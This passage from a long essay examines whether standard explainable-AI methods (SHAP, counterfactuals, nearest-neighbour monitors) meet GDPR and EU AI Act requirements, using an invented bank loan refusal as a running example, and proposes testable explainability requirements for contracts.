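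Novack warns that a chain of thought may not match the model's actual reasoning, and recommends higher faithfulness for uses such as healthcare. But the post's overall score gives faithfulness no more weight than convenience.

### Do stored neighbours show why the model answered?

As an improvement, Novack proposes a monitor that works alongside the language model. It compares each new output with stored examples to find the most similar ones (its nearest neighbours). According to the post, a company could then say that the model responded as it did "because it saw something similar before". The total rises from 3.0 to 3.8, mainly because the monitor gives the same explanation every time and offers engineers clearer feedback.

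The claim would be true of a model that makes its own decisions by nearest neighbours. *Wrapper Boxes* explains that a known set of training examples determines each of that model's decisions, so showing a user those examples shows what the decision was based on. Novack's monitor finds the neighbours separately, after the language model has already produced its output by other means.

Suppose the bank's monitor finds an old refusal letter that also mentions a short employment history. This shows that the two letters are alike, but not that the language model was trained on the old one, because the monitor's collection need not come from the training data. If the old letter exists only in that collection, it has no influence on the language model's output, and deleting it would change only the monitor's explanation.

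If the bank did use the old letter in training, "saw" would be accurate, but "because" would still need evidence. The most similar record may not be the most influential one, as with the borrower who paid 4 days late. Yu and colleagues found that similarity between a model's internal representations was a poor guide to which documents had taught it a fact.

The monitor could still help staff spot outputs unlike anything the bank has approved before, or handle similar cases consistently. Novack acknowledges that the monitor reflects observable behaviour and not the model's internals, yet raises the faithfulness score from 2 to 3 and calls the resulting rationale faithful. The Scorecard defines faithfulness as matching what the model actually did, and similar examples don't establish that. The post thus offers a search for similar data as an explanation of why the model responded as it did,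 although the Cloud Security Alliance's own AI Controls Matrix has separate controls for data provenance and explainability.

A later version of the Scorecard uses the acronym SCORE, for Sound, Consistent, Optimize, Readable and Easy. In *Why “The AI Explained It” Isn't Good Enough*, Novack says that soundness (the new name for faithfulness) and consistency determine whether people can trust an explanation, while the other three criteria concern whether it helps them make decisions. This grouping is an improvement because it separates trust from convenience, but the final score is still a plain average of all five, so a consistent but false explanation could do well. If the bank's letter gave every refused applicant the same invented reason, it might get 1 for soundness, 1 for optimization and 5 for each of the others, an average of 3.4. The programme of OWASP's European security conference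 lists a talk on the Scorecard by Novack (2026) for 25 June 2026.

Novack had a commercial interest in the subject. Aiceberg, which contributed the 2025 post, employed Novack as a product manager to help businesses build explainability into their AI systems. The post recommends a type of monitor but does not mention whether Aiceberg sells one. By the time of the SCORE version, Novack worked on AI security at another company, Cranium, and taught courses for Shostack + Associates, which published the article.

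## Do standard explanation methods supply what EU law asks for?

The bank's formula doesn't give reasons for its output, so someone has to explain the refused loan by another method. The two standard kinds of explanation for single decisions are feature attributions, often SHAP scores, and counterfactual explanations. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies a method, but companies that must explain their decisions will probably consider these two first. The bank's formula is simple enough that both can be checked by hand.

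### Shapley values

SHAP uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a payout among players who earned it together, which comes from game theory. In the loan example, the players are the three features, and the payout is the gap between the applicant's score and that of some reference, such as the average applicant. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start with the reference's income, debts and late payments.
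2. Replace them one at a time with the applicant's own figures, and note how much each replacement changes the score.
3. Do this in every possible order (six, with three features), and average the changes for each feature.

In symbols, the contribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(S and i) − f(S)]

S is the set of features replaced before i, and f(S) is the model's output once they are replaced. The contributions always add up to the whole gap.

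The order matters when features interact, for instance if a model penalises late payments more heavily for people with large debts. The bank's formula is linear and has no interactions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that SHAP has a closed form for linear models. Each contribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value.

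| | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution | Typical refused applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 32 | 40 | 2 × (32 − 40) = −16 | 30 | 2 × (32 − 30) = +4 |
| Debts (thousand euros) | 10 | 8 | −3 × (10 − 8) = −6 | 12 | −3 × (10 − 12) = +6 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0 | −20 × (2 − 0) = −40 | 2 | −20 × (2 − 2) = 0 |
| Score | 494 | 556 | −62 | 484 | +10 |

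Both sets of contributions are correct, but they explain different comparisons. The first explains why the applicant scored 62 points less than average, and late payments account for 40 of those points. The second explains why she scored 10 points more than a typical refused applicant. Late payments contribute nothing to that difference because both people have two of them. If her refusal came with only the second set, she would learn that her income and debts had helped her and that nothing had counted against her. That would hardly describe the principles the bank "actually applied", as the EU's highest court requires.

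The bank must also decide whether to explain the score or the decision. Suppose it explains the decision, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and again compares her with the average applicant. Her late payments then get a contribution of −1, while her income and debts get 0, because only the late payments ever take the score below 520. But a higher income would also have got her the loan, so a contribution of zero doesn't mean that the feature could not have changed the result.

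### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual method searches for an input that is close to the applicant's but gets a different result. For the refused applicant there are many, including these:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| An income of 45,000 euros, not 32,000 | 520 |
| No late payments | 534 |
| Debts of 1,000 euros, not 10,000 | 521 |
| An income of 35,000 euros and only one late payment | 520 |

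Which of these is closest depends on how many euros of income count as equal to one late payment, and there is no mathematical answer to that. With realistic data, there are many more counterfactuals to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features.

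A counterfactual may also be no help to an applicant who wants to reapply, because it may depend on something she can't change, such as a past late payment. Huang and Grote add that counterfactuals often ignore how features such as income and savings affect one another, and may therefore recommend unrealistic changes.

People tend to conclude more from a counterfactual explanation than follows from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter.

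Similar assumptions hold for the invented bank's formula, in which more income never lowers the score and age plays no part, but they can fail with more complicated models. Günther and colleagues give the example of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, where going further in the recommended direction could turn the approval back into a refusal. The applicant cannot know which sort of model her bank uses.

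They propose that providers add an "explanation card" listing the conclusions that are safe to draw. One card, for an applicant in a German credit dataset, recommends opening a savings account and putting 100 marks in it. According to the card, larger savings would also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a new job or a different number of dependants might alter the decision. This would make the provider responsible for working out what an explanation means, which is now left to the applicant.

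Lenders may give reason codes, which are brief reasons such as "late payments". According to *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), earlier research found that these codes often name features that could not alter the decision if changed. But in experiments where a refusal had a single reason, the codes helped people get a better result as often as counterfactuals did.

### A ranking for the AI Act

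Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which explanation methods suit which articles of the AI Act. They reviewed 30 surveys covering over 100 methods and kept the ten methods that at least ten surveys cited. They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three concern faithfulness, including whether an explanation leaves out features that mattered. Two concern robustness, including whether similar cases get similar explanations, and two concern how short or detailed the explanation is.

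ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every one after checking the literature. The lawyer in the team decided which properties each provision demands. On that lawyer's reading, Article 86 requires explanations to be faithful, stable and short, but not to cover the model's complete rationale. A method's final score averages its results for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, with less weight on properties that the Act only partly requires. The researchers excluded methods of the wrong type, such as those that explain only single decisions when a provision calls for documentation of the whole system.

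| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 (explanation for the person affected) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 (information for deployers and overseers) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

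Anchors finds a short rule that is enough to keep the model's decision the same in most similar cases. RuleSHAP imitates the model with a set of readable rules, and partial dependence plots show how the average output changes with one feature. The comparison also included DiCE, a counterfactual method. DiCE isn't among the top three for Article 86, but its published rating is 0.67, the same as RuleSHAP's, so the order below first place means little.

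SHAP's lead is larger, but it depends heavily on two top ratings, one for including every feature that mattered and one for including no others. If both ratings were 3 out of 5, SHAP would fall just behind Anchors under Article 86. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking stayed the same when they changed the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings themselves. They also say that the top ratings apply to exact Shapley values, and that common approximations may be less faithful. Günther and colleagues are more critical, and cite research showing that SHAP can be too unstable to be informative about complex models.

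None of the seven properties covers the choice of reference group, which changed the value attributed to the applicant's late payments from −40 to 0 even though both calculations were exact. The ranking is best read as a shortlist for engineers. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations suit cooperative situations, such as a developer debugging a model, but not adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a decision when it expects a complaint. The developer wants the most revealing explanation available, while the bank may not. They say that a complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason. The bank therefore has to choose a method, its settings and a reference group, and it can choose those that produce the explanation that is hardest to contest.

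They ran several small experiments to show how much these choices matter:

- On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a person about whom they agreed.
- On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.
- On breast cancer data, the SHAP scores of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.
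- In an artificial example, a change of reference group moved nearly all the attribution from one feature to another, much as it did for the refused applicant.

The first two results are less damaging than they look, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways and a faithful explanation ought to reflect that. The breast cancer result is more worrying, because an auditor would want an explanation to reveal when a model has learned nothing. Bordt and colleagues accept the objection that different methods measure different things and should not be expected to agree, but reply that the provider still decides which of those things the applicant sees.

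Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately, in ways that outsiders may not detect.

Bordt and colleagues recommend that examiners ignore the explanations and test the system directly. For example, an examiner who can submit cases to the bank's model could compare its decisions about men and women with similar finances. The applicant can't do this, but an authority might be able to. Górski points out that Article 74(13) of the AI Act even allows market surveillance authorities to see source code.

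Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is nearly as sceptical. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) accepts that explanation methods are useful for research and for improving models, but questions whether anyone can use them securely and reliably to assess AI products or protect consumers. The problems include disagreement between methods and the risk of manipulation, according to a summary by the technology industry association Silicon Saxony, *BSI white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published*. The BSI wrote the paper partly for experts on the committees implementing the AI Act.

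The BSI's warning is compatible with the ranking, since SHAP could be the best of ten methods and still not be good enough for an assessor. A provider who put SHAP scores in the technical documentation would be following the ranking, but the warning gives the assessor good reason to ask for direct tests as well.

### Could an explanation show that the refusal was wrong?

The clerk typed 10,000 euros of debt instead of 1,000, but every attribution and counterfactual calculated from that figure would still have been faithful to the formula. Compared with the average applicant, her debts would contribute −6 points instead of the +21 that the correct figure would give, and nothing in the −6 would reveal the mistake. The attributions also don't show whether it was lawful to refuse her.

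Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that this is a general limit of popular explanation methods. They ask what would oblige a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. One ground is that the applicant would have repaid. A somewhat weaker ground is that her true data did not justify a refusal at the level of risk the lender accepts.

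Suppose a counterfactual shows that someone almost identical to the applicant would have got the loan. She may feel that two such similar people should be treated alike. Even if she is right, it follows only that the bank made a mistake about one of them, and the mistake could be the other person's approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for Anchors and LIME. Each can reveal at most that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant, and most models are wrong somewhere. (Their proofs don't cover Shapley values, but a footnote calls one version of them inadequate for the same purpose.)

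They recommend three other kinds of evidence:

- Incorrect data: if the applicant can prove that her debts were 1,000 euros, the formula gives her 521 points. The bank could not easily refuse her then without doubting its own formula.
- Disagreement between equally good models: suppose the bank's procedure could just as well have produced ten different formulas, and three of them would approve her. Whichever decision is right, the procedure has an estimated chance of at least 30% of getting her case wrong.
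- Information the model ignored: she might have savings larger than the loan, which the formula does not consider.

The second kind is weaker than the others. A 30% chance of error is a reason to look at the case again, but a bank could reasonably say it isn't a reason to approve the loan.

Counterfactuals can do more to support challenges to the lender's standards, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was at the centre of a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. It would help his case if a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still need to connect the result to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work. A counterfactual such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough by itself to make a case for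 discrimination.

Attributions seem less suited to this. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing* reports that the size of the attributions did not identify the hiring decisions that had changed, so its system tests what happens when proxies for protected characteristics change.

However, the counterfactuals that expose discrimination are rarely the ones a company would offer as advice, because people can't easily change their race or age. There may also be many to test. A model might reject a Black woman who would have succeeded only if she had been both white and a man, so testing each characteristic separately isn't enough. With five characteristics that have two values each, there are 31 combinations of changes to test.

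The two papers disagree partly because they set different standards for an explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only for enough to trigger a review. A suspicious counterfactual may well meet the lower standard. Both papers propose much the same remedy, letting people try a limited number of their own what-ifs on the model. The applicant could then enter her real debts and see the score rise to 521.

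### Justification instead of explanation

Górski's more basic objection is that technical explanations answer developers' questions. A company that passes them on to consumers formally complies with a transparency requirement but leaves the consumers no better off, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point, citing Edwards and Veale, that an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

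As evidence, Górski cites studies, some of them Górski's own, in which lawyers saw the output of methods such as SHAP and LIME. Some were shown texts with the passages that had influenced the model highlighted, and were unsure what to make of them. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally work with. Courts have sometimes accepted very little, too. An appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the overall weights for all cases, not the reasons for one person's result. (That was in 2023, before the EU's highest court ruled on the matter.)

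Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody arrived at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). Technical methods deal with discovery, but Górski wants borrowers to get judgment-like reasons, which belong to justification. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, already move towards justification. Under them, a company should explain which categories of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the profile and how it used the profile in the decision. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

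An applicant could argue with a justification more easily than with a contribution of −40. But lawyers' confusion over highlighted text is weak evidence about borrowers, who might easily understand "an income of 45,000 euros would have been enough". A justification can also be persuasive without being true, and the bank's letter about a short employment history reads like a justification. A higher court can overturn a judgment because the judge's reasons are bad, whereas correcting the bank's letter would not change the formula or the score.

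Górski would keep technical explanations, and suggests that language models could write justifications from the facts of a case and the output of technical methods, supported by a layer of logical rules. The justification would still depend on a faithful account of what the formula did.

Researchers have made slow progress in connecting explanation methods with legal requirements. A 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The finding concerns research papers, and companies may be doing better or worse. Sovrano and colleagues similarly complain that earlier surveys concentrated on algorithms and did not match them systematically to legal requirements.

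### The Court's hint

The EU's highest court came close to recommending counterfactual explanations in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which gives their defenders a good reply to some of these criticisms. The SAFE Finance Blog, from a financial research institute in Frankfurt, calls the Court's suggestion "pragmatic-sounding".

Huang and Grote quote Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularised counterfactual explanations, as claiming that these could help people contest decisions and protect them better than the GDPR was then expected to. Counterfactuals are easy to generate and understand, and a company can provide them without revealing how its model works, which should reduce disputes over trade secrets.

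Counterfactuals also fit the Court's suggestion better than SHAP scores, which came first in the AI Act ranking. Shapley values compare the applicant with other people, while the Court was referring to a change in her own data. The ranking concerns a different law, but Article 86 of the AI Act also requires an explanation that is meaningful to the person affected, and a bank would probably prefer to write one explanation that satisfies both laws.

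With the invented formula, the bank could easily tell the applicant what change in each feature would have reversed the decision. A bank with a more complicated model would have to choose among hundreds of counterfactuals, and the applicant would have to trust its choice. If she complained, a data protection authority with access to the model could test the counterfactuals the bank left out.

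## Would a shared vocabulary repair the requirements?

A shared vocabulary can repair a requirement only if wording caused the problem, as it did for some of the mismatches described so far. In other cases, no reliable method exists, the company benefits from a flattering account, or a supplier holds the evidence.

### What a definition would have changed

A definition would most clearly help in the bank's contract for an "interpretable" scoring system. A supplier who follows Rudin would deliver a readable formula, while one who follows NIST could deliver a neural network with a helpful screen. One sentence defining the word in the contract would settle which one the bank gets. If the Cloud Security Alliance had defined the explainability evaluation in GRC-14 as a test of explanations, model cards alone would not have met the requirement.

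It is harder to say what a definition would have done for the AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed to define transparency as using all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make a system's output interpretable by its provider and user. Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues (2023), who examined the drafts in *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, thought this could make explanation methods compulsory once those methods were good enough to help users. But people might then have argued about what "interpretable" means instead. The final Act describes transparency in its preamble, but its binding articles do not define the word.

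Another of the Parliament's proposals, its draft of the right to an explanation, would have helped the loan applicant more. It covered "the main parameters of the decision taken and the related input data", whereas Article 86 covers only the decision's "main elements". Under the draft, the bank would probably have had to show her the 10,000 euros of debt that the clerk typed by mistake. The draft would have helped her by listing what she should receive, without defining "explanation".

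### When no method works

Suppose the bank used a large language model to judge loans, and a regulator asked which training records had led to a refusal. Even if everyone agreed that this meant training-data attribution, the bank couldn't give a dependable answer, because current methods often miss the documents from which a model learned a particular thing.

Feature attribution has a subtler problem. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that popular methods give credit to features that have no connection with what the model is trying to predict. In their simplest example, a model has to predict Y from two features. X₂ is unrelated to Y, and X₁ is a mixture of the two:

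X₁ = Y − X₂

The features sum to Y exactly, so the best linear model gives each a weight of 1. X₂ is useless by itself, but it cancels the noise in X₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues also give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model might adjust each reading for age. Age can then appear important in SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, and in the weights of a simple linear model. A doctor might wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

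Haufe and colleagues blame the lack of formal problem definitions, because researchers rarely state what someone may conclude from an explanation. A definition would help, but mainly by showing that the methods don't do what they are meant to do. The criticism matters more to a bank that wants to know who repays loans, because a suppressor could mislead it. It matters less to an applicant who asks how the formula produced her score, because she needs to know every feature in it, including suppressors.

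### When the explainer gains, or the evidence is elsewhere

In its letter, the bank cited a short employment history, which was not among the principles it had applied. An ambiguous word did not cause this, because the GDPR already requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". A bank that wants fewer complaints might still prefer a reason that sounds hard to dispute.

Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, mention a more elaborate version called "fair washing", in which someone finds fair-looking rules that imitate an unfair model. A stricter definition of "explanation" would rule out some of these tricks on paper, but somebody independent would still have to compare the explanation with the model. (Research has shown that companies could do this, not how many of them do.)

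A company may also be unable to explain a decision honestly because it lacks the records. This happens often, according to *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. One decision can depend on models, data, business rules and people at several companies. Many companies log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the threshold. Suppliers also update the models they host, so a system the bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

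ETSI already recommends logging software versions, but a contract is still needed to oblige suppliers to keep such records and hand them over. A definition can help if it determines who must give the explanation, as the broad reading of "decision" did in the SCHUFA case.

### Why the gap persists

For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design about the use of AI in the public sector. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision. They also discussed an algorithm that flags possible welfare fraud in France and explored a map of citations between academic papers.

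All the experts knew about legal appeals, but some had never come across designers' research on "contestability". One of them used the word "redress" instead. Another said that "the different disciplines are not talking to each other". The map displayed the gaps between fields, so it may have prompted this remark, although the expert said it matched their experience. The interviews show how specialists can miss relevant work because it goes by another name, but not how common the problem is, since the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts.

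The experts also used "explainability" to mean both understanding how a system works, which Schmude and colleagues call descriptive, and understanding the reasons for its decisions and for using it at all, which they call normative. This resembles Górski's distinction between explanation and justification. One expert remarked that a description does not show that a decision is correct or legitimate.

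Some participants had belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. According to one, nobody in the group doubted that explainability was a fundamental requirement. Another admitted, "We put as principle something that wasn't really possible 100%." The group kept the requirement partly because it matters for contesting decisions, but asked for explanations only "to the extent possible", with measures such as traceability as a fallback. To define explainability precisely, the group would have had to say how much was possible, which might have been harder to agree on. It left that question to the people who later wrote laws, standards and software.

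### Does better wording produce better explanations?

Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested this with 194 graduate students, most of whom had worked or interned in data science. The students had to explain a device that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They wrote explanations of the device in general and of individual diagnoses.

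In the first experiment, 124 students received either a one-sentence policy or the same sentence with a detailed list of requirements. Some policies also stated a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. These differences had little effect. Students in every group tended to report the model's accuracy, which only the long policy required, and rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, which both versions required.

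In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed list and the teachers graded them on compliance. Compliance rose for most requirements, although only 20% of the students said which personal data the device had used. The explanations were barely easier to understand. Nahar and colleagues judged that 86% of the explanations for individual diagnoses required machine learning expertise, compared with 88% in the first experiment. One student had printed only the SHAP values for the top row of pixels.

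No patients or nurses judged the explanations, and the students had about eight hours and no training in medical communication. The experiments didn't compare definitions of "explanation". But the long policy listed what an explanation of a diagnosis should contain, including the reading level, and this made little difference. That is fairly good evidence that clear wording is not enough when the people who must follow it don't know how to write for patients.

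### One lexicon for all fields

The most direct remedy would be for everyone to use the same definitions. Graziani and colleagues proposed a set after a 2021 workshop with 18 invited experts. To illustrate the problem, they imagine engineers and legislators discussing the transparency of a car. The engineers think of how the pistons drive the engine, while the legislators think of what a driver needs to know to start, steer and stop.

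Under Graziani and colleagues' global definition, an AI system is interpretable if people can translate its workings and outputs into understandable language "without affecting the validity of the system". A common definition would help newcomers, and a contract could cite it. But Graziani and colleagues also accept approximate translations and explanations that a separate method adds later. Both of the bank's suppliers could therefore claim to meet the definition, one with a readable formula and the other with a neural network and a set of explanations.

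Alongside its global definition of interpretability, the proposed taxonomy keeps separate definitions for EU law, sociology and symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules). The sociological definition requires a relationship of trust between a person and a machine. Graziani and colleagues say they don't want to impose one taxonomy on everyone. That is sensible, but it means their proposal helps people translate between fields more than it gives them a single vocabulary.

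Schneeberger and colleagues propose that scientists vote on definitions. Organisers would collect definitions from influential papers and ask the papers' authors and people at major conferences to rate how precise, clear and comprehensive each one is. They might repeat the vote until opinions converged. The best argument for a vote is that it could give researchers a common position. Researchers have little influence on technical standards, while large companies can lobby the committees that write them.

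However, the voters would be specialists in explainable AI, so the winning definition might suit them better than borrowers or auditors. A high clarity rating also would not show that companies following the definition produced the right evidence. The EU's highest court would still decide what "transparent" means in the GDPR, whatever definition the specialists chose.

### Different layers for different people

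Preece and colleagues accept that people want different things, and propose to connect the explanations in one record with three layers. The first, traceability, records what happened inside the model. The second, justification, presents the reasons for an output in meaningful terms, and the third, assurance, relates the system's behaviour to wider rules or policies. For a program that identifies gorillas in photographs, the layers might be:

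1. a map of the pixels that influenced the answer
2. labels showing that those pixels depict features of a gorilla
3. examples showing that the program doesn't mistake people for gorillas.

The main advantage of linking the layers is that the bank could give the applicant a short reason and its developers the full calculation, and anyone with access to both could check that they agree. But the first layer would contain nothing for "short employment history" to link to.

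The weakness is that every other layer depends on the first. Preece and colleagues acknowledge that full transparency is realistic only for small models, and that methods for tracing what influenced a larger model can be unstable. With a large neural network, the bank might have three layers that are consistent with one another but not with the model. The applicant would also have to trust the bank's links between layers unless she or an authority could see the layers beneath her own.

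### Formal definitions before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define what an explanation is for, and how to test it, before they invent more methods. Few of the papers in their survey formally defined an objective. In a separate questionnaire, 18 of 34 researchers and practitioners chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten cited rigorous research. Eight either hadn't checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

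A formal definition can make explanation methods testable. Haufe and colleagues require that any feature a method marks as important be statistically associated with what the model predicts. Anyone can check a method against this requirement on artificial data in which the associations are known, and the popular methods fail. Without such a criterion, researchers could go on treating whatever a method highlights as important by definition.

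One objection is that foundations take years, while a rough method may help someone now. Another is that many current methods are so flawed that discarding them would be better than building theories around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want to set clear goals for future methods rather than prove theorems about bad ones. Researchers could also formalise the wrong question. For example, a method could pass the test for statistical association and still not tell the applicant what would have got her the loan.

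### Saying what the words are for

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that the broad words are worth repairing. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical definition captures them. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, so when they ask for it they mistake one possible solution for the problem. Someone who suspects a bank of discrimination might learn more by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex than by studying the model.

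Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, agree that such problems may have other solutions but don't see this as a reason to stop defining the word. They suggest that interpretation means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. In their view, neural networks are already explainable, because a complicated explanation is still an explanation. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this distinction between interpretation and explanation rather arbitrary and out of line with how computer scientists talk, so the attempt to clarify the vocabulary added another disputed meaning.

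Beisbart and Räz also consider Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". Interpretability may be valuable in itself, or as an all-purpose means, like money, which people save without knowing exactly what they will spend it on. A bank might similarly want a readable formula for questions that nobody has asked yet. This is a good reason to keep studying interpretability, but a weaker reason to put the word in a contract without defining it, because the supplier has to know what to deliver.

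Software engineers have a practical way to be more specific about explainability. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) describes it as relative to particular aspects of a system and groups of people. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) turns this into a template, in which a system must be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to a stated object.

The template still needs a test. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) list ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement, including that it should be verifiable and have only one interpretation. They built a tool that uses a language model to help engineers apply the list. One of its weaker results was a requirement for explanations that would make a mathematics app "easier to understand". It left out which parts were confusing, when the explanations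 should appear and how anyone could tell whether they worked. Obaidi and colleagues left correctness off the list because nobody can tell whether a requirement reflects what people need without asking them.

### Four requirements for one loan

Suppose the bank's contract says, "The system shall be explainable." The bank could replace that sentence with four requirements, each stating who needs an answer, what their question is, what it is about, and how to test the requirement. The numbers in the tests are only examples.

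| Recipient | Question | Object | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which figures did the bank use, and what value of each would have got me the loan? | Her refusal | The figures match the log, and changing any one of them to the stated value gives at least 520 points. Nine out of ten trial readers can repeat the values correctly. |
| Bank's reviewer | Were the figures right, and how did each affect the score? | The same refusal, with the applicant's papers | In a trial, reviewers find nine out of ten typing errors that the bank has planted in old cases. |
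| Security auditor | Which software and data produced the score and the letter, and has anyone altered the record? | The log | Rescoring 50 cases of the auditor's choice gives the logged scores, and an integrity check detects a change to a copy of the log. |
| Model's developer | How would scores change without certain training records? | The formula and the records behind it | The estimates are within two points of the scores from a formula fitted without those records. |

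To satisfy the applicant's requirement, the bank could write that it used an income of 32,000 euros, debts of 10,000 euros and two late payments, and add that she would have got the loan if her income had been 45,000 euros, her debts had been 1,300 euros or she had made no late payments. She could then see that the debt figure was wrong. The letter about employment history would not meet the requirement, because the log contains no figure for employment history. SHAP scores would not meet it either, even if they were faithful, because they don't show what would have changed the result.

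Meeting the reviewer's requirement takes results from the trial with planted errors. In the applicant's case, a reviewer with the right information would find the clerk's error by comparing the entry with her papers. Neither a survey in which reviewers said they trusted the system nor a high average on Novack's Scorecard would be enough.

For the security auditor, the bank would need to log the version of the formula and the pass mark. Language models choose words partly at random, so the bank couldn't expect to reproduce the letter word for word. The log should therefore also contain the model's version, its instructions, and a hash of the letter. If a supplier hosts the model, the bank has to get the version record from that supplier. Neither a model card nor a perfectly accurate account of why late payments matter would meet this requirement.

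The developer can satisfy the last requirement by refitting the formula, which takes little computation with only three features. Neither a record of where the data came from nor a list of similar borrowers would suffice. If the bank wanted the same assurance about the language model it uses to write letters, it might find no method that passes the test. In that case, it should narrow or drop the requirement rather than accept text the model generates about its own training data.

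Requirements this specific suit contracts and technical standards better than laws. Schneeberger and colleagues note that legislators write in general terms because a law has to cover many kinds of software and can't change with each new technique. Specific requirements also leave things out. None of these four would reveal whether the formula disadvantages women, or oblige the bank to defend taking off 20 points for each late payment. The bank would need further requirements for those questions. It could also ask for a formula short enough for its staff to work out by hand, in case someone raises a question nobody foresaw.
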